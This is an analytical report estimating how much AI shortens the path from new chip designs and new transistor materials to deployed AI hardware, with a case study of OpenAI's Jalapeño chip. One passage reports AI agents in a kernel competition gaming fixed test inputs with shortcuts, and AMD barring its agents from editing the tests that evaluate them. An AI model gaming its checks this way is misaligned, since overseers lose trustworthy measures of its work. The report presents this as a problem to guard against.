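A rival can't simply copy these programs, because a fast kernel depends on chip details such as how much memory is next to each computing unit. *KernelEvolve* estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to write each kernel for each type of chip. If a new chip needs 1,000 kernels at five weeks each, a hundred experts would need almost a year to write them. Meta's hardware changes every 12 to 18 months, so they would soon have to redo much of that work.

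A chip maker can also lose customers because of poor software. Shan and colleagues report that Microsoft stopped buying AMD's AI chips after the MI300X because of unreliable memory and poor software, and skipped the next two versions. Microsoft has since announced that it will install the MI455X.

AI coding agents are reducing Nvidia's advantage. Meta's agent cut kernel development time from weeks to hours, even for Meta's own chip. That chip was missing from the models' training data, so engineers gave the agent its documentation. Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, used Claude over a weekend to get the company's serving software running on AMD hardware. AMD's driver and compiler already existed, so this was much less work than supporting a new chip.

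AI also improves software more where people have tuned it less. *KForge* (Sereda, Bartan and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to write kernels for Nvidia and Intel chips. On an Nvidia chip, a whole model ran only 2% faster than with Nvidia's own software. On an Intel graphics card, a set of 37 small tasks ran about five times faster than with standard tools.

### Three unplanned models on Jalapeño

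OpenAI's Jalapeño provides the strongest evidence that AI can shorten this work, because the chip had no existing software. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to bring three unplanned models (GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5) to high performance on the chip within two months.

DeepSeek R1 was a useful test because it uses an unusual form of attention, the operation that relates each piece of text to earlier ones. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI had no kernels for it before the test, and that Codex wrote them without help from the company's kernel engineers. Some Jalapeño kernels are about 3,000 lines long. Throughput more than doubled at some settings in less than two weeks.

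AI-written programs ran selected attention and mixture-of-experts blocks in GPT-OSS 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than programs written by human experts. A mixture-of-experts block sends each piece of text through only a few of the model's many subnetworks. If the improved blocks had taken up half of the model's running time, running them 1.8 times faster would make the whole model only about 1.3 times faster.

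That comparison measures how fast the programs run, not how quickly AI wrote them. The two-month figure is better evidence of time saved, but OpenAI does not say how long people would have taken. If the three models needed 30 new kernels and ten experts shared the work, the experts would have taken 6 to 24 weeks at Meta's two to eight weeks per kernel. Two months would then mean anything from no saving to an almost threefold speedup.

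OpenAI also designed Jalapeño to be predictable for AI to program. A chip without that advantage could take longer.

### What the tests left out

SemiAnalysis tested Jalapeño with its InferenceX benchmark, using single requests with about 8,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of input and 1,000 of output. OpenAI supplied all the numbers. SemiAnalysis watched the runs in OpenAI's laboratory but did not run its full set of tests. It confirmed that the models' school mathematics scores were about as good on Jalapeño as on Nvidia chips.

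Shan and colleagues point out that most of the comparisons were with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, although Jalapeño's real competitor is the newer Rubin. The comparisons also did not include the largest or newest open models, which are harder to get running on a new chip.

The biggest omission was long conversations. SemiAnalysis has a separate test, AgentX, that replays recorded coding-agent sessions. Its median request has 140,000 input tokens and about 400 output tokens. Most of the input repeats earlier parts of the session, so the serving system has to store the results of processing those parts, find them again and sometimes move them between chips. A test with short, unrelated requests barely uses the software that does this.

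*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that a widely used serving program ran the new Kimi K3 model on AMD's MI355X from the first day, but only for short requests, and was unusable for realistic sessions in the first week. AMD's software also lacked a function for copying data in batches, so moving stored conversations into the server's main memory was slow. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* notes that a test with fixed-length requests would never have used this function.

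Shan and colleagues call Jalapeño's software proven and expect the remaining obstacles to be mostly hardware, but TechInsights considers the software's immaturity a weak point. TechInsights' view fits the evidence better, since nobody has published results for Jalapeño on long sessions. Still, fast kernels remove a large part of the work, and AI can help with the serving system too.

### An unfamiliar digital chip

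AI models are good at CUDA because they were trained on many examples of it. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (Chun, 2026) cites a test in which an older model, GPT-5.2, wrote correct kernels for 92% of tasks in CUDA but only 14% in a language with little public code.

Chun's agents overcame this problem on an accelerator from FuriosaAI, whose programming language has little documentation. They first summarized the manual, measured the chip with small test programs and collected 141 rules about what the compiler and chip would accept. They spent the rest of a 12-day competition improving three kernels, and the entry placed 7th of 79. The final kernels were on average 9.3 times faster than the organizers' versions, and each took at most 25% longer than the estimated minimum time to move the model's weights.

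The agents also cheated by proposing shortcuts that worked only because the competition used fixed test inputs. Chun accepted some of these before banning them. AMD had a similar problem and now prevents its agents from editing the tests used to evaluate their kernels. Checking AI-written software therefore takes up some of the time AI saves by writing it.

### Devices that compute differently

FuriosaAI's chip is unusual but still digital. The correct output of a kernel is known, so agents can automatically test thousands of attempts and keep the fastest one that produces it. This is harder with a device that does not calculate exactly.

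An analog device can multiply by storing each of a model's weights as an electrical conductance and applying each input as a voltage. The resulting currents add up on a shared wire, which gives the sum of the products in one step. But the conductances drift, and every measurement contains noise. If each of a model's 64 layers added an independent error of 1%, the combined error would be about 8%. Some models might tolerate that, but others would give much worse answers.

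Engineers have three main ways to deal with such errors:

- They can use new numerical methods, such as repeating a calculation and averaging the results. This is expensive, because reducing random noise tenfold takes 100 repetitions.
- They can retrain the model with similar errors added, so that it learns to tolerate them. For a large model this could take months, and the added errors have to match those of the real device.
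- They can look for a new algorithm that needs less precision.

Only the third option may work for a probabilistic device, which produces a 0 or a 1 at random with a probability that engineers can adjust. Estimating a probability near one half to within about one percentage point takes 2,500 samples, and ten times more precision takes 250,000. Using the device for ordinary arithmetic would waste its advantages. It needs algorithms in which random samples are themselves useful, and perhaps a different kind of model.

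AI could propose and test many such methods in simulation. But to judge them, researchers have to measure the accuracy of a whole model, which takes much longer than timing one kernel. They also need real devices to find errors the simulation missed. So although the Jalapeño results apply well to other digital accelerators, they are weak evidence of how fast AI could solve these problems.

### Racks, trials and electricity

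While programmers work on the software, other engineers have to install the chips in data centers. A Jalapeño system has one rack of 128 accelerators and a second rack of ordinary processors. According to Shan and colleagues, the two racks together need about 160 kilowatts, and the network can connect 2,048 accelerators across 16 such systems. The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips* reports talks about installing some 300 megawatts of these chips at one site. If all that power went to the racks, the site would have about 1,900 pairs of racks, containing about 240,000 accelerators.

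Problems with the rack can delay the use of a good chip. AMD's Helios rack combines 72 accelerators with network switches, and Shan and colleagues report that its production is growing slowly because the cabling is difficult and the connections are unreliable. Nvidia had trouble with similar cables and removed them from its next design, but AMD learned of this too late to do the same. AI might find the cause of such a fault quickly, but workers would still have to repair or rebuild the racks.

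Customers usually try a new system before installing thousands of them. AMD says OpenAI had access to Helios systems for several months before deployment, which gave OpenAI's engineers time to prepare software and debug the system with AMD. OpenAI plans to start using Helios in the second half of 2026 and speed up installation during 2027. AI can shorten the debugging, but a customer may still want to see how the system behaves over several months of real work.

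Getting electricity to a data center can take longer than getting the chips. The power supply depends on the grid connection, cooling and backup generators, and Shan and colleagues say grid connections are repeatedly ready later than the hardware and construction. Some companies avoid the wait by generating power on site with gas turbines. New chips can also replace old ones at an existing site if its cooling and power supply suit the new racks.

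#### Proof across a large fleet

A fault that hardly matters in one chip can become a constant problem in a large fleet. If each accelerator fails once every five years on average, a group of 2,048 would have a failure about every 21 hours, and a site with 240,000 would have one about every 11 minutes. The operator needs software that detects failures and moves work to other accelerators, as well as staff and spare parts for repairs.

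Small trials cannot find all the rare faults. If a fault occurs on average once per million chip-hours, one rack of 128 chips would take almost 11 months to show it once, while 10,000 chips would take about four days. Proof of reliability therefore has to wait until the manufacturing ramp has supplied enough chips. As in lifetime tests, adding more chips does not help find faults that appear only with age.

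### What can start before the chips arrive

Much of the software work can begin on a simulator, as the table shows.

| Task | Before chips arrive | With real hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Driver and compiler | Write them and run small programs | Fix faults that the simulator missed |
| Kernels | Check the answers and estimate the speed | Make the final speed improvements |
| New numerical methods | Test them with assumed errors | Test them with the device's real errors |
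| Serving system | Replay recorded requests on a simplified model | Run long sessions for many users |
| Racks, cooling and network | Test with heaters and existing network equipment | Test complete racks at full load |
| Power supply | Build it | Confirm that it handles the racks' changing demand |
| Fleet reliability | Practice responding to simulated failures | Collect months of data from many chips |

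OpenAI's simulator predicts Jalapeño's performance to within 5% of measurements on the real chip. That is accurate enough to reject a poor design, but less useful for judging small improvements. On the largest kernel in Chun's project, most single changes gained 1.5–3%. Twenty successive gains of 2% would make a kernel almost 1.5 times faster, yet a simulator with a 5% error might not reliably detect any of them. Chun also found that the compiler's predicted timing did not reveal small gains on the device.

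AI agents therefore compete for the first chips. Chun had up to 36 agents but could run only two jobs on the hardware at a time. Each job took up to 70 seconds, which allowed about 100 full-length jobs an hour. AMD has the same problem on a larger scale. Each of its engineers may now run dozens of agents that need processors for testing, and AMD already has too few processors for its engineers' existing work. A company that sets aside more early chips for programming could get more from AI, but it would have fewer for validation and customer trials.

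### Separate ranges for software and installation

The software estimates start from 12 months, the middle value for this stage, for a new digital accelerator. They start from 36 months for an analog or probabilistic device because it also needs new methods or retrained models. Times in the table are in months.

| Case | New methods and retraining | Compiler, driver and kernels | Numerical checks | Serving system and links | Total | Software speedup |
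|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, without AI | 0 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 1 |
| Digital, low | 0 | 4 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 9 | 1.3 |
| Digital, middle | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.4 |
| Digital, high | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Analog or probabilistic, without AI | 20 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 36 | 1 |
| Analog or probabilistic, low | 18 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 30 | 1.2 |
| Analog or probabilistic, middle | 12 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 20 | 1.8 |
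| Analog or probabilistic, high | 6 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 10 | 3.6 |

Meta, Jalapeño and Chun's project provide evidence for the kernel savings, which are the best-supported figures. The high digital case is close to Jalapeño's progress after three months of work on real chips, so Jalapeño is not an independent test of it. The figures for new methods and retraining are judgments, with no comparable project to support them.

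Installation also starts from 12 months, assuming that the building and its power supply are ready. These times are judgments too.

| Case | Customer trial | Rack assembly and repairs | Fleet reliability | Total (months) | Installation speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 1 |
| Low | 3.5 | 4 | 4 | 11.5 | 1.04 |
| Middle | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 10.5 | 1.1 |
| High | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 8 | 1.5 |

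Software work and installation mostly happen at the same time, so the slower one determines how long the stage takes. For a digital accelerator, installation is the slower one in every case with AI. In the middle case, the software work becomes 2.4 times faster, but the whole stage becomes only 1.1 times faster. The same installation range applies to a new transistor in a familiar processor, which needs little new software.

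For an analog or probabilistic device, the software takes longer than installation in all three cases, so the stage speeds up by about 1.2, 1.8 or 3.6 times. The gain would be somewhat smaller if customers waited for finished software before starting their trials. If a site had to wait two years for a grid connection, AI would shorten the stage for a digital accelerator only if it also sped up the connection.

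## OpenAI's Jalapeño chip as a test of the method

OpenAI designed Jalapeño with the chip company Broadcom, and enough of the project's dates are public to test the estimates for the later stages. OpenAI partly credits AI for the nine-month design, but the whole project will take about three and a half years to reach high volume, so even a large percentage cut in design time would shorten the project by a much smaller percentage.

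### From first hiring to high volume

Shan and colleagues date the tape-out to November 2025, so their 16 months from first hiring begin in about July 2024.

| Date | Event | Months from start |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | OpenAI begins hiring the team | 0 |
| February 2025 | Initial design begins (inferred) | 7 |
| November 2025 | Tape-out | 16 |
| Late May 2026 | First chips arrive (inferred) | 22 |
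| June 2026 | Samples run AI models in the laboratory | 23 |
| August 2026 | A second version is in the factory | 25 |
| End of 2026 | First deployment (planned) | 29 |
| End of 2027 | Most of the output (planned) | 41 |

The February date comes from counting back nine months from tape-out. The May date comes from Shan and colleagues, who wrote in late August that engineers had worked with real chips for only three months. The first chips therefore came back about six months after tape-out, including the time to package them with their memory.

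The second version, called B0, does about 25% more work per watt. If it also takes six months to come back from the factory and is the version OpenAI mass-produces, it would arrive around the start of 2027, when the ramp is due to begin.

Reports about deployment seem to conflict because they describe different quantities of chips. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported that Broadcom started shipping Jalapeño in the quarter that ended August 2. Those shipments were probably small, since Shan and colleagues wrote later that month that OpenAI had only engineering samples. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* reported that OpenAI expected a limited number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027.

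On December 2, 2026, Eastmoney's *OpenAI计划打造定制芯片数据中心 已与软银旗下SB Energy开始洽谈* (2026) still described the first deployment as planned for the end of the year. Sina Finance's *OpenAI 商谈将其"Jalapeño"AI 芯片部署至* (2026) cited a person saying that large-scale shipments would not start until the end of 2027. That fits Shan and colleagues' forecast that output would rise gradually during 2027, with most of it coming at the end of the year.

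Broadcom was planning for high volume before anyone had tested a chip. In March 2026 it expected OpenAI to deploy more than a gigawatt of the chips in 2027, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). By September the forecast was 1.3 gigawatts. At 160 kilowatts per 128 accelerators, that would power about a million accelerators.

Some of those chips may be finished before a data center is ready for them. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors that memory shortages and construction delays can hold up deployment, CRN reported. SB Energy is still negotiating loans to build a data center that may house 300 megawatts of Jalapeño chips. The plan is to produce most of the chips by the end of 2027, so some may not enter service until 2028.

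### Nine months or sixteen

OpenAI counts its nine months from "initial design", which it does not define. Shan and colleagues count from the first hiring and write that design work began in mid-2024. If architects were already deciding then what the chip should contain, the nine-month figure leaves out part of the circuit design stage.

The nine months end at tape-out, according to the body of OpenAI's June announcement, although its summary line describes them as the time from "design to production". Most of the production is due about two years after tape-out. The first published test results came in August 2026, another nine months after tape-out.

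The table shows the speedup on each clock if the design would normally have taken 24 months, so that the project saved 15.

| Clock | With a 24-month design (months) | With a nine-month design (months) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial design to tape-out | 24 | 9 | 2.67 |
| First hiring to tape-out | 31 | 16 | 1.94 |
| First hiring to planned first deployment | 44 | 29 | 1.52 |
| First hiring to most of the planned output | 56 | 41 | 1.37 |
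| A new device's 16-year path, shortened by 15 months | 192 | 177 | 1.08 |

A headline could truthfully report any of the first four speedups, as long as it also named the clock.

### What a faster design did for the whole project

The 41 months consist of seven months before the initial design, nine months of design and 25 months after tape-out. With a 24-month design, the project would have taken 56 months, so making the design 2.67 times faster makes the whole project 1.37 times faster. Even if the design had taken no time, the project would still have needed 32 months, which limits the end-to-end speedup to 1.75 under Amdahl's law.

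The result depends on how long such a design normally takes. Futurum Group writes that 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out "is considered fast" for a leading AI accelerator. Techtime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* describes the same range as typical for an advanced chip and says development often takes longer. Neither source cites a survey. The table also includes the 12-month cycle that AMD described in 2024 and the 36-month upper end of Krishna and colleagues' estimate.

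| Normal design time (months) | Design speedup | Total with normal design (months) | End-to-end speedup | End-to-end speedup if design were instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.33 | 44 | 1.07 | 1.38 |
| 18 | 2 | 50 | 1.22 | 1.56 |
| 24 | 2.67 | 56 | 1.37 | 1.75 |
| 36 | 4 | 68 | 1.66 | 2.13 |

Even these figures may overstate the speedup, because Futurum counts from the concept, and OpenAI may have had its concept well before February 2025. If the normal 24 months should be compared with 16 months instead of nine, the old total is 49 months and the end-to-end speedup is only 1.2. If the normal time is 18 months, the speedup is 1.05.

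The calculation also assumes that getting from tape-out to high volume would still have taken 25 months without AI. OpenAI says AI helped with bring-up, and its models wrote many of the kernels. If this saved another five months, the total without AI would be 61 months and the speedup 1.49. But memory, packaging and data centers might have been more readily available for a chip that taped out 15 months later. If that chip had then reached high volume in 20 months instead of 25, the total without AI would be 51 months and the speedup just 1.24.

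### How much of the saving came from AI

OpenAI credits the nine months to close cooperation between its hardware and software engineers, Broadcom's expertise, and its own AI models. It does not say how much time each one saved.

OpenAI's account of how it used AI makes a real saving in calendar time plausible. In August OpenAI wrote that AI had helped the team explore possible implementations and had shortened the cycles of design, measurement and verification. According to Futurum Group, Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, described engineers starting hundreds of agents to run verification, timing and area optimization overnight. The agents read the logs, look for the cause of each failure and adjust the settings of the design tools, which completes work that would otherwise have waited until morning. AI also made parts of the chip smaller, which improved the chip without bringing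 forward its planned date.

Broadcom's help is probably the strongest rival explanation for the short schedule. Futurum says Broadcom had spent a decade developing advanced packaging, much of it for Google's AI chips, and argues that without such a partner the schedule would probably lengthen toward the industry norm. OpenAI's team was also experienced. Ho had worked on several generations of those Google chips and had earlier co-founded a company that made chip-verification tools, according to Optica's *Richard Ho*.

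Shan and colleagues suggest that, besides the generous spending and practical design choices, starting from scratch helped because the chip did not have to support older software. Money alone does not seem to be enough, since in their view Meta's and Microsoft's chip programs have achieved less despite running for much longer.

Jalapeño also uses an existing factory process, a version of TSMC's 3-nanometer technology that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Using an existing process explains why the project could take 41 months instead of well over a decade, but it explains much less of the difference between nine months and 24, because most ordinary chip designs use one too.

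Jalapeño took about 15 months from initial design to the first chips, similar to the 13 months that Arm claims for a project built from finished circuit blocks. The projects are not equivalent because OpenAI started from scratch, but Arm's figure shows that a short schedule alone is not evidence that AI helped.

If AI accounted for half of the 15 months saved, the design would have taken 16.5 months without it and the whole project 48.5, an end-to-end speedup of 1.18. If AI accounted for a third, the speedup would be 1.12. Public evidence is not enough to determine AI's share, but the project had so many other advantages that a speedup between 1.1 and 1.2 is easier to defend than 1.37, which assumes AI saved all 15 months.

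Futurum proposes watching whether OpenAI's second chip, which was already deep in development in August, arrives faster than the first. That would show whether the speed can be sustained, but the second team will also have more experience and finished circuits to reuse. Comparing Jalapeño with another new Broadcom chip of similar size, made on the same process but designed by engineers who used less AI, would be more informative.

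### Jalapeño against the stage estimates

The estimates for a familiar device can be compared with Jalapeño's actual schedule. Neither circuit design nor validation includes the time between tape-out and the arrival of the first chips, so the table adds six months for it, a figure taken from Jalapeño itself. All times are in months.

| Part of the path | Without AI | Low | Middle | High | Jalapeño |
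|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit design | 24 | 18 | 10 | 4 | 9, or 16 from first hiring |
| Making and packaging the first chips | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Validation and manufacturing ramp | 24 | 21.5 | 18 | 13.5 | 19, partly planned |
| Total | 54 | 45.5 | 34 | 23.5 | 34, or 41 from first hiring |

AI does little to shorten the missing six months, so including them lowers the middle-case speedup from 1.71 (48/28) to 1.59 (54/34).

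Jalapeño matches the middle case exactly by OpenAI's count of the months, and falls between the low and middle cases by the longer count. The exact match is partly luck, and it is weaker evidence than a successful forecast because Jalapeño's dates were public before the estimates were made. More than a year of the schedule also hasn't happened yet. If the ramp slipped by six months, the total would be 40 months even by OpenAI's count.

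The match is also weak evidence of how much of the speedup came from AI. The estimates assume that only AI changes, but OpenAI also had Broadcom's help, plenty of money and an experienced team. If those advantages saved several months, AI's contribution was closer to the low case.

The table omits software and installation because they can overlap with the ramp. Jalapeño will be a better test of these steps once OpenAI publishes how long the first systems took to install and how reliably they run.

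Jalapeño provides no evidence about discovery, device design or process integration, because its transistors had been through all three stages before OpenAI started work on the chip. Those stages take 11 of the 16 years in the middle estimates for a new device. To test whether AI can reduce the number of full wafer runs from six to four, researchers would need the records of a project that took a new transistor into a factory.

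## Estimates for four kinds of new hardware

Jalapeño skipped the first three stages because factories were already making its transistors. Most proposals for new hardware cannot skip that many. The table sorts these proposals into four kinds by how much of the hardware already exists.

| Kind | Current example | Stages it skips |
|---|---|---|
| New digital design on an existing process | OpenAI's Jalapeño | Discovery, device design and process integration |
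| New computing method using devices that factories already make | Mythic's analog chips, which multiply with flash memory cells | Discovery, device design and most of process integration |
| New material added above ordinary transistors | A prototype with carbon nanotube transistors and memory above silicon | Discovery, if laboratories already understand the device |
| New transistor material or other non-silicon technology | Transistors with MoS2 channels | None |

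A new computing method uses existing devices in a new way. The American company Mythic stores a model's weights in flash memory cells, which factories have made for decades. Its method needs no new manufacturing sequence, but it does need the design tools and numerical methods described earlier for analog devices. It may also need some further process integration, because a cell that reliably stores a 0 or a 1 can be too imprecise to store one of many values.

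### Building upward from silicon

A new material is easier to introduce above a chip's ordinary transistors than in place of them, because the silicon underneath still does the most demanding work and the added devices can be larger and slower. Stanford University's *Researchers unveil groundbreaking 3D chip to accelerate AI* (2025) describes such a chip, which four American universities developed with the contract manufacturer SkyWater. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Technical Session at IEDM* (2025), SkyWater built carbon nanotube transistors and resistive memory, which stores a bit as a high or low resistance, on top of finished silicon circuits. It kept the temperature at or below 415 °C to protect the layers below.

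The chip read data and computed four times as fast as a silicon version with the same memory and area. Simulations of taller chips showed gains of up to 12 times on real AI workloads. The nanotube transistors performed about as well as the silicon ones they replaced, but only at the 90- and 130-nanometer generations, which are more than 20 years old.

StatNano (2019) reported in July 2019 that the project, then about a year old, had just received the first wafer from a commercial factory with nanotube transistors and memory stacked on one another. The complete memory and logic circuits followed in December 2025, almost six and a half years later. That is more than twice the three years the middle estimate allows for process integration, and the chip is still a prototype. SkyWater is much smaller than TSMC or Intel, so a leading manufacturer might have moved faster, but the estimate for an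 added layer could easily be too short.

The same material can take either route. imec plans to use MoS2 and related materials first in simple, flat devices, such as the power switches that turn blocks of a chip on and off. These devices would sit among the wiring or on the back of the wafer, where there is more room. imec expects to solve many of the manufacturing problems there before it puts the material into the main transistors. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) places the first chip generation with these switches in the early 2030s and the generation with the new material in its main transistors around 2041.

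### A new transistor, stage by stage

A new transistor material has to go through all seven stages. The first table applies a set of illustrative speedups to the 18-year example.

| Stage | Old time (years) | Speedup | New time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Device design | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Process integration | 5 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Circuit design | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Validation | 1 | 1.25 | 0.8 |
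| Manufacturing ramp | 2 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| Software adoption | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 18 | 1.95 | 9.2 |

Three stages become four times faster, but the whole path becomes only 1.95 times faster. Process integration's share of the path grows from 28% to 36%.

The second table replaces these inputs with the ranges from the earlier sections. For circuit design and validation, it uses the longer times that apply to an unfamiliar device. It also includes six months to make and package the first chips. All times are in months.

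| Stage | Without AI | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 60 | 40 | 20.4 | 12 |
| Device design | 36 | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Process integration | 36 | 33 | 20 | 12 |
| Circuit design | 36 | 32 | 21 | 12 |
| Making the first chips | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Validation | 24 | 23 | 20.5 | 17.5 |
| Manufacturing ramp | 12 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 8 |
| Software adoption | 12 | 11.5 | 10.5 | 8 |
| Total | 222 | 186 | 125.9 | 87.5 |
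| End-to-end speedup | 1 | 1.19 | 1.76 | 2.54 |

AI shortens the path from 18.5 years to 15.5 in the low case, 10.5 in the middle case and a little over seven in the high case. The middle-case speedup is below the 1.95 given by the illustrative inputs, mainly because those inputs made device design, circuit design and software adoption each four times faster. The stage estimates support speedups of only 2, 1.7 and 1.1 for those three stages, respectively.

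In the middle case, discovery, device design, process integration, circuit design and validation each take 18 to 21 months, so making any one of them instant would shorten the path by at most a sixth.

The low case assumes that AI does badly in every stage, and the high case assumes that it does well in every stage. The stages depend partly on the same ability, so these cases are less extreme than they would be if the stages were independent. For example, an AI that is good at choosing experiments would reduce the number of rounds in discovery, device design and process integration.

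Overlapping the stages shortens the path but hardly changes the speedup. If all of circuit design took place during process integration, the path would take 186 months without AI and about 106 in the middle case, which is still 1.76 times faster. The 13-month ageing test would also fit within process integration in the middle case, where that stage takes 20 months, but not in the high case, where it takes 12.

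### The four kinds compared

The next table gives the total years for each of the four kinds, assuming the stages run one after another. The total for the new design uses the estimates for a familiar device throughout. The total for the new computing method uses the longer estimates for circuit design and for software on an analog device, and the familiar-device estimates for validation. The added layer goes through the same stages as the new transistor, except discovery.

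| Kind | Without AI | Low | Middle | High | Middle speedup | Years saved in middle case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New digital design | 5.5 | 4.8 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| New computing method | 8.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Added layer | 13.5 | 12.2 | 8.8 | 6.3 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| New transistor | 18.5 | 15.5 | 10.5 | 7.3 | 1.8 | 8 |

The speedups are similar, between 1.5 and 1.8 in the middle case. A new digital design skips the slow early stages, where AI could remove many learning rounds, leaving a mix of fast design work and slow physical work. The years saved differ much more. AI saves more than four times as many years on a new transistor as on a new digital design, but the transistor still arrives almost seven years later if both projects start together.

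For MoS2 transistors, much of the path is already complete. If discovery and device design were finished in mid-2026, when imec and its partners presented their manufacturing route, the remaining stages would take 10.5 years without AI, with data-center use starting around the end of 2036. In the middle case, those stages would take a little over seven years and end in late 2033.

imec's date of about 2041 is later than both. It is also later than imec used to expect, since Bits&Chips reported an earlier roadmap that put the same generation in 2036. Part of the difference is unsolved engineering. In January 2025 imec named three critical obstacles, which were factory-compatible contacts, controllable doping (adding impurities to tune how the material conducts) and combining two complementary types of transistor. By June 2026 it had put both types on the same wafer, Semiconductor Today reported,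 so at least the third obstacle is shrinking.

But some of the difference is the same kind of waiting that delayed the FinFET. Under the roadmap, chipmakers first stack silicon transistors on top of one another and adopt the new channel only when they can't improve silicon any further. Even if AI made the new transistor ready by 2034, chipmakers might not want it yet. AI might even delay the switch by helping engineers improve silicon transistors.

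Companies with less access to advanced silicon have a reason to develop alternatives quickly. The Chinese start-up Yuanjiwei was founded in February 2025 to make chips from these materials, according to China Daily. TrendForce's *China’s Yuanjiwei Eyes 5nm-Equivalent Chips Without EUV by 2029* (2026) reports that the company has opened a pilot line for 200-millimeter wafers and aims to match a 90-nanometer silicon process by the end of 2026 and a 5-nanometer one by 2029. If it succeeds, process integration will have taken about four years, only slightly longer than the middle estimate without AI. But Yuanjiwei may miss these targets, since Samsung and Intel both missed easier ones.

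### Which input matters most

The total for a new transistor is 125.9 months when every stage is at its middle value. To show which speedup matters most, the table gives the total when one stage is changed to its low or high value and the others stay at their middle values.

| Stage changed | Total with low speedup (months) | Total with high speedup (months) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 145.5 | 117.5 | 28 |
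| Process integration | 138.9 | 117.9 | 21 |
| Circuit design | 136.9 | 116.9 | 20 |
| Device design | 137.9 | 119.9 | 18 |
| Validation | 128.4 | 122.9 | 5.5 |
| Software adoption | 126.9 | 123.4 | 3.5 |
| Manufacturing ramp | 126.9 | 124.4 | 2.5 |

Discovery matters most here, partly because it is the longest stage and partly because its speedup is uncertain. The last three stages together take more than three years in the middle case, but they matter little because AI does not change them much under any of the assumptions.

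How long a stage takes without AI can matter more than how much AI speeds it up. Suppose the new transistor needs a kind of machine that nobody sells yet, so process integration takes ten years without AI instead of three. AI can shorten this wait only a little, so the low speedup of 1.1 applies. If every other stage gets its middle speedup, the path takes 18 years with AI, compared with 25.5 without it. Needing a new machine adds seven and a half years to the middle case, more than three times the difference that the speedup of discovery makes.

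MoS2 transistors seem to avoid this problem for now. Tom's Hardware reports that imec and its partners printed channels 28 nanometers long, with gates 50 nanometers apart, in a single exposure on a standard extreme ultraviolet machine, without needing the newer High-NA machines that print finer patterns. But the roadmap puts gates 39 nanometers apart even before the new channels arrive, so a competitive version may still need better machines.

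### When candidates fail

The estimates so far assume that the device succeeds, but most candidates probably won't. If each has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one of n independent candidates succeeds is:

1 − 0.8ⁿ

This gives 67% for five candidates and 89% for ten. Trying many devices could therefore make at least one success likely even when each device is unlikely to succeed, and AI is good at producing candidates.

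However, the candidates have to be independent, and similar materials share weaknesses. MoS2, WS2 and WSe2 are atom-thin crystals, so all three have the difficulties with the gate insulator and doping described earlier.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that some shared flaw rules out the entire family, and that each material has a 40% chance of success if there is no such flaw. Each still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success is now only 46% with five candidates and just under 50% with ten. No number of additional candidates would raise it above 50%. Five candidates with unrelated weaknesses, such as a nanotube, an optical device and three others that have little in common, would be more likely to produce a success than ten similar crystals.

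Processors combine transistors that switch on with a positive gate voltage and transistors that switch on with a negative one. Silicon works well for both, but imec explains that nobody has found an atom-thin material that does, so a processor made from these materials needs two of them. MoS2 suits the first type and WSe2 looks most promising for the second. If each had an independent 45% chance of working, there would be about a 20% chance that both work.

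Factories also limit how many candidate devices can be made. NW AI Hub, a US research program for AI hardware, lists five kinds of device that could go in layers above silicon. Three had been made in commercial US factories, by only two companies, SkyWater and GlobalFoundries. The hub credits the other two kinds to Stanford alone. Using AI to propose more devices would not create more room on those production lines.

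Faster process integration would help here. Suppose a factory can work on two candidates at a time, each with an independent 20% chance of success. At three years each, it can finish six in ten years, for a 74% chance of at least one success. If AI cuts the work to 20 months, as in the middle case, the factory can finish 12, and the chance rises to 93%. AI could also help by screening out bad candidates early. If that raised each candidate's chance from 20% to 30%, the chance of at least one success among five would rise from 67% to 83%, with no additional factory time.

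### AI that improves during the project

The stage estimates also treat AI's abilities as fixed, although AI will keep improving during a project that lasts ten years. Suppose a stage would take four years at today's speed, and AI's effect on it rises steadily from 1 times today's speed to 3 times over those four years. After t years, the speed is 1 + t/2, and the amount of work done, measured in years at today's speed, is:

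t + t²/4

The stage ends when this reaches 4, after about 2.5 years, so its speedup is 1.6. That is well below the factor of 3 that AI would eventually have reached, because the stage ends before AI reaches that factor and much of the work takes place while AI is still slow.

Waiting for physical work reduces the time AI saves. If half of the stage is physical work that AI cannot speed up, and this work is spread evenly through the stage, the stage takes about 3.2 years instead of 2.5.

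AI may speed up the late stages more than today's evidence suggests. On the middle path for a new transistor, validation starts about seven years after the first laboratory device, so evidence of what AI could do in 2026 will be about seven years old by then. If discovery and device design get their middle speedups and every later stage gets its high speedup, the path takes 8.5 years instead of 10.5, and the end-to-end speedup rises from 1.76 to 2.2.

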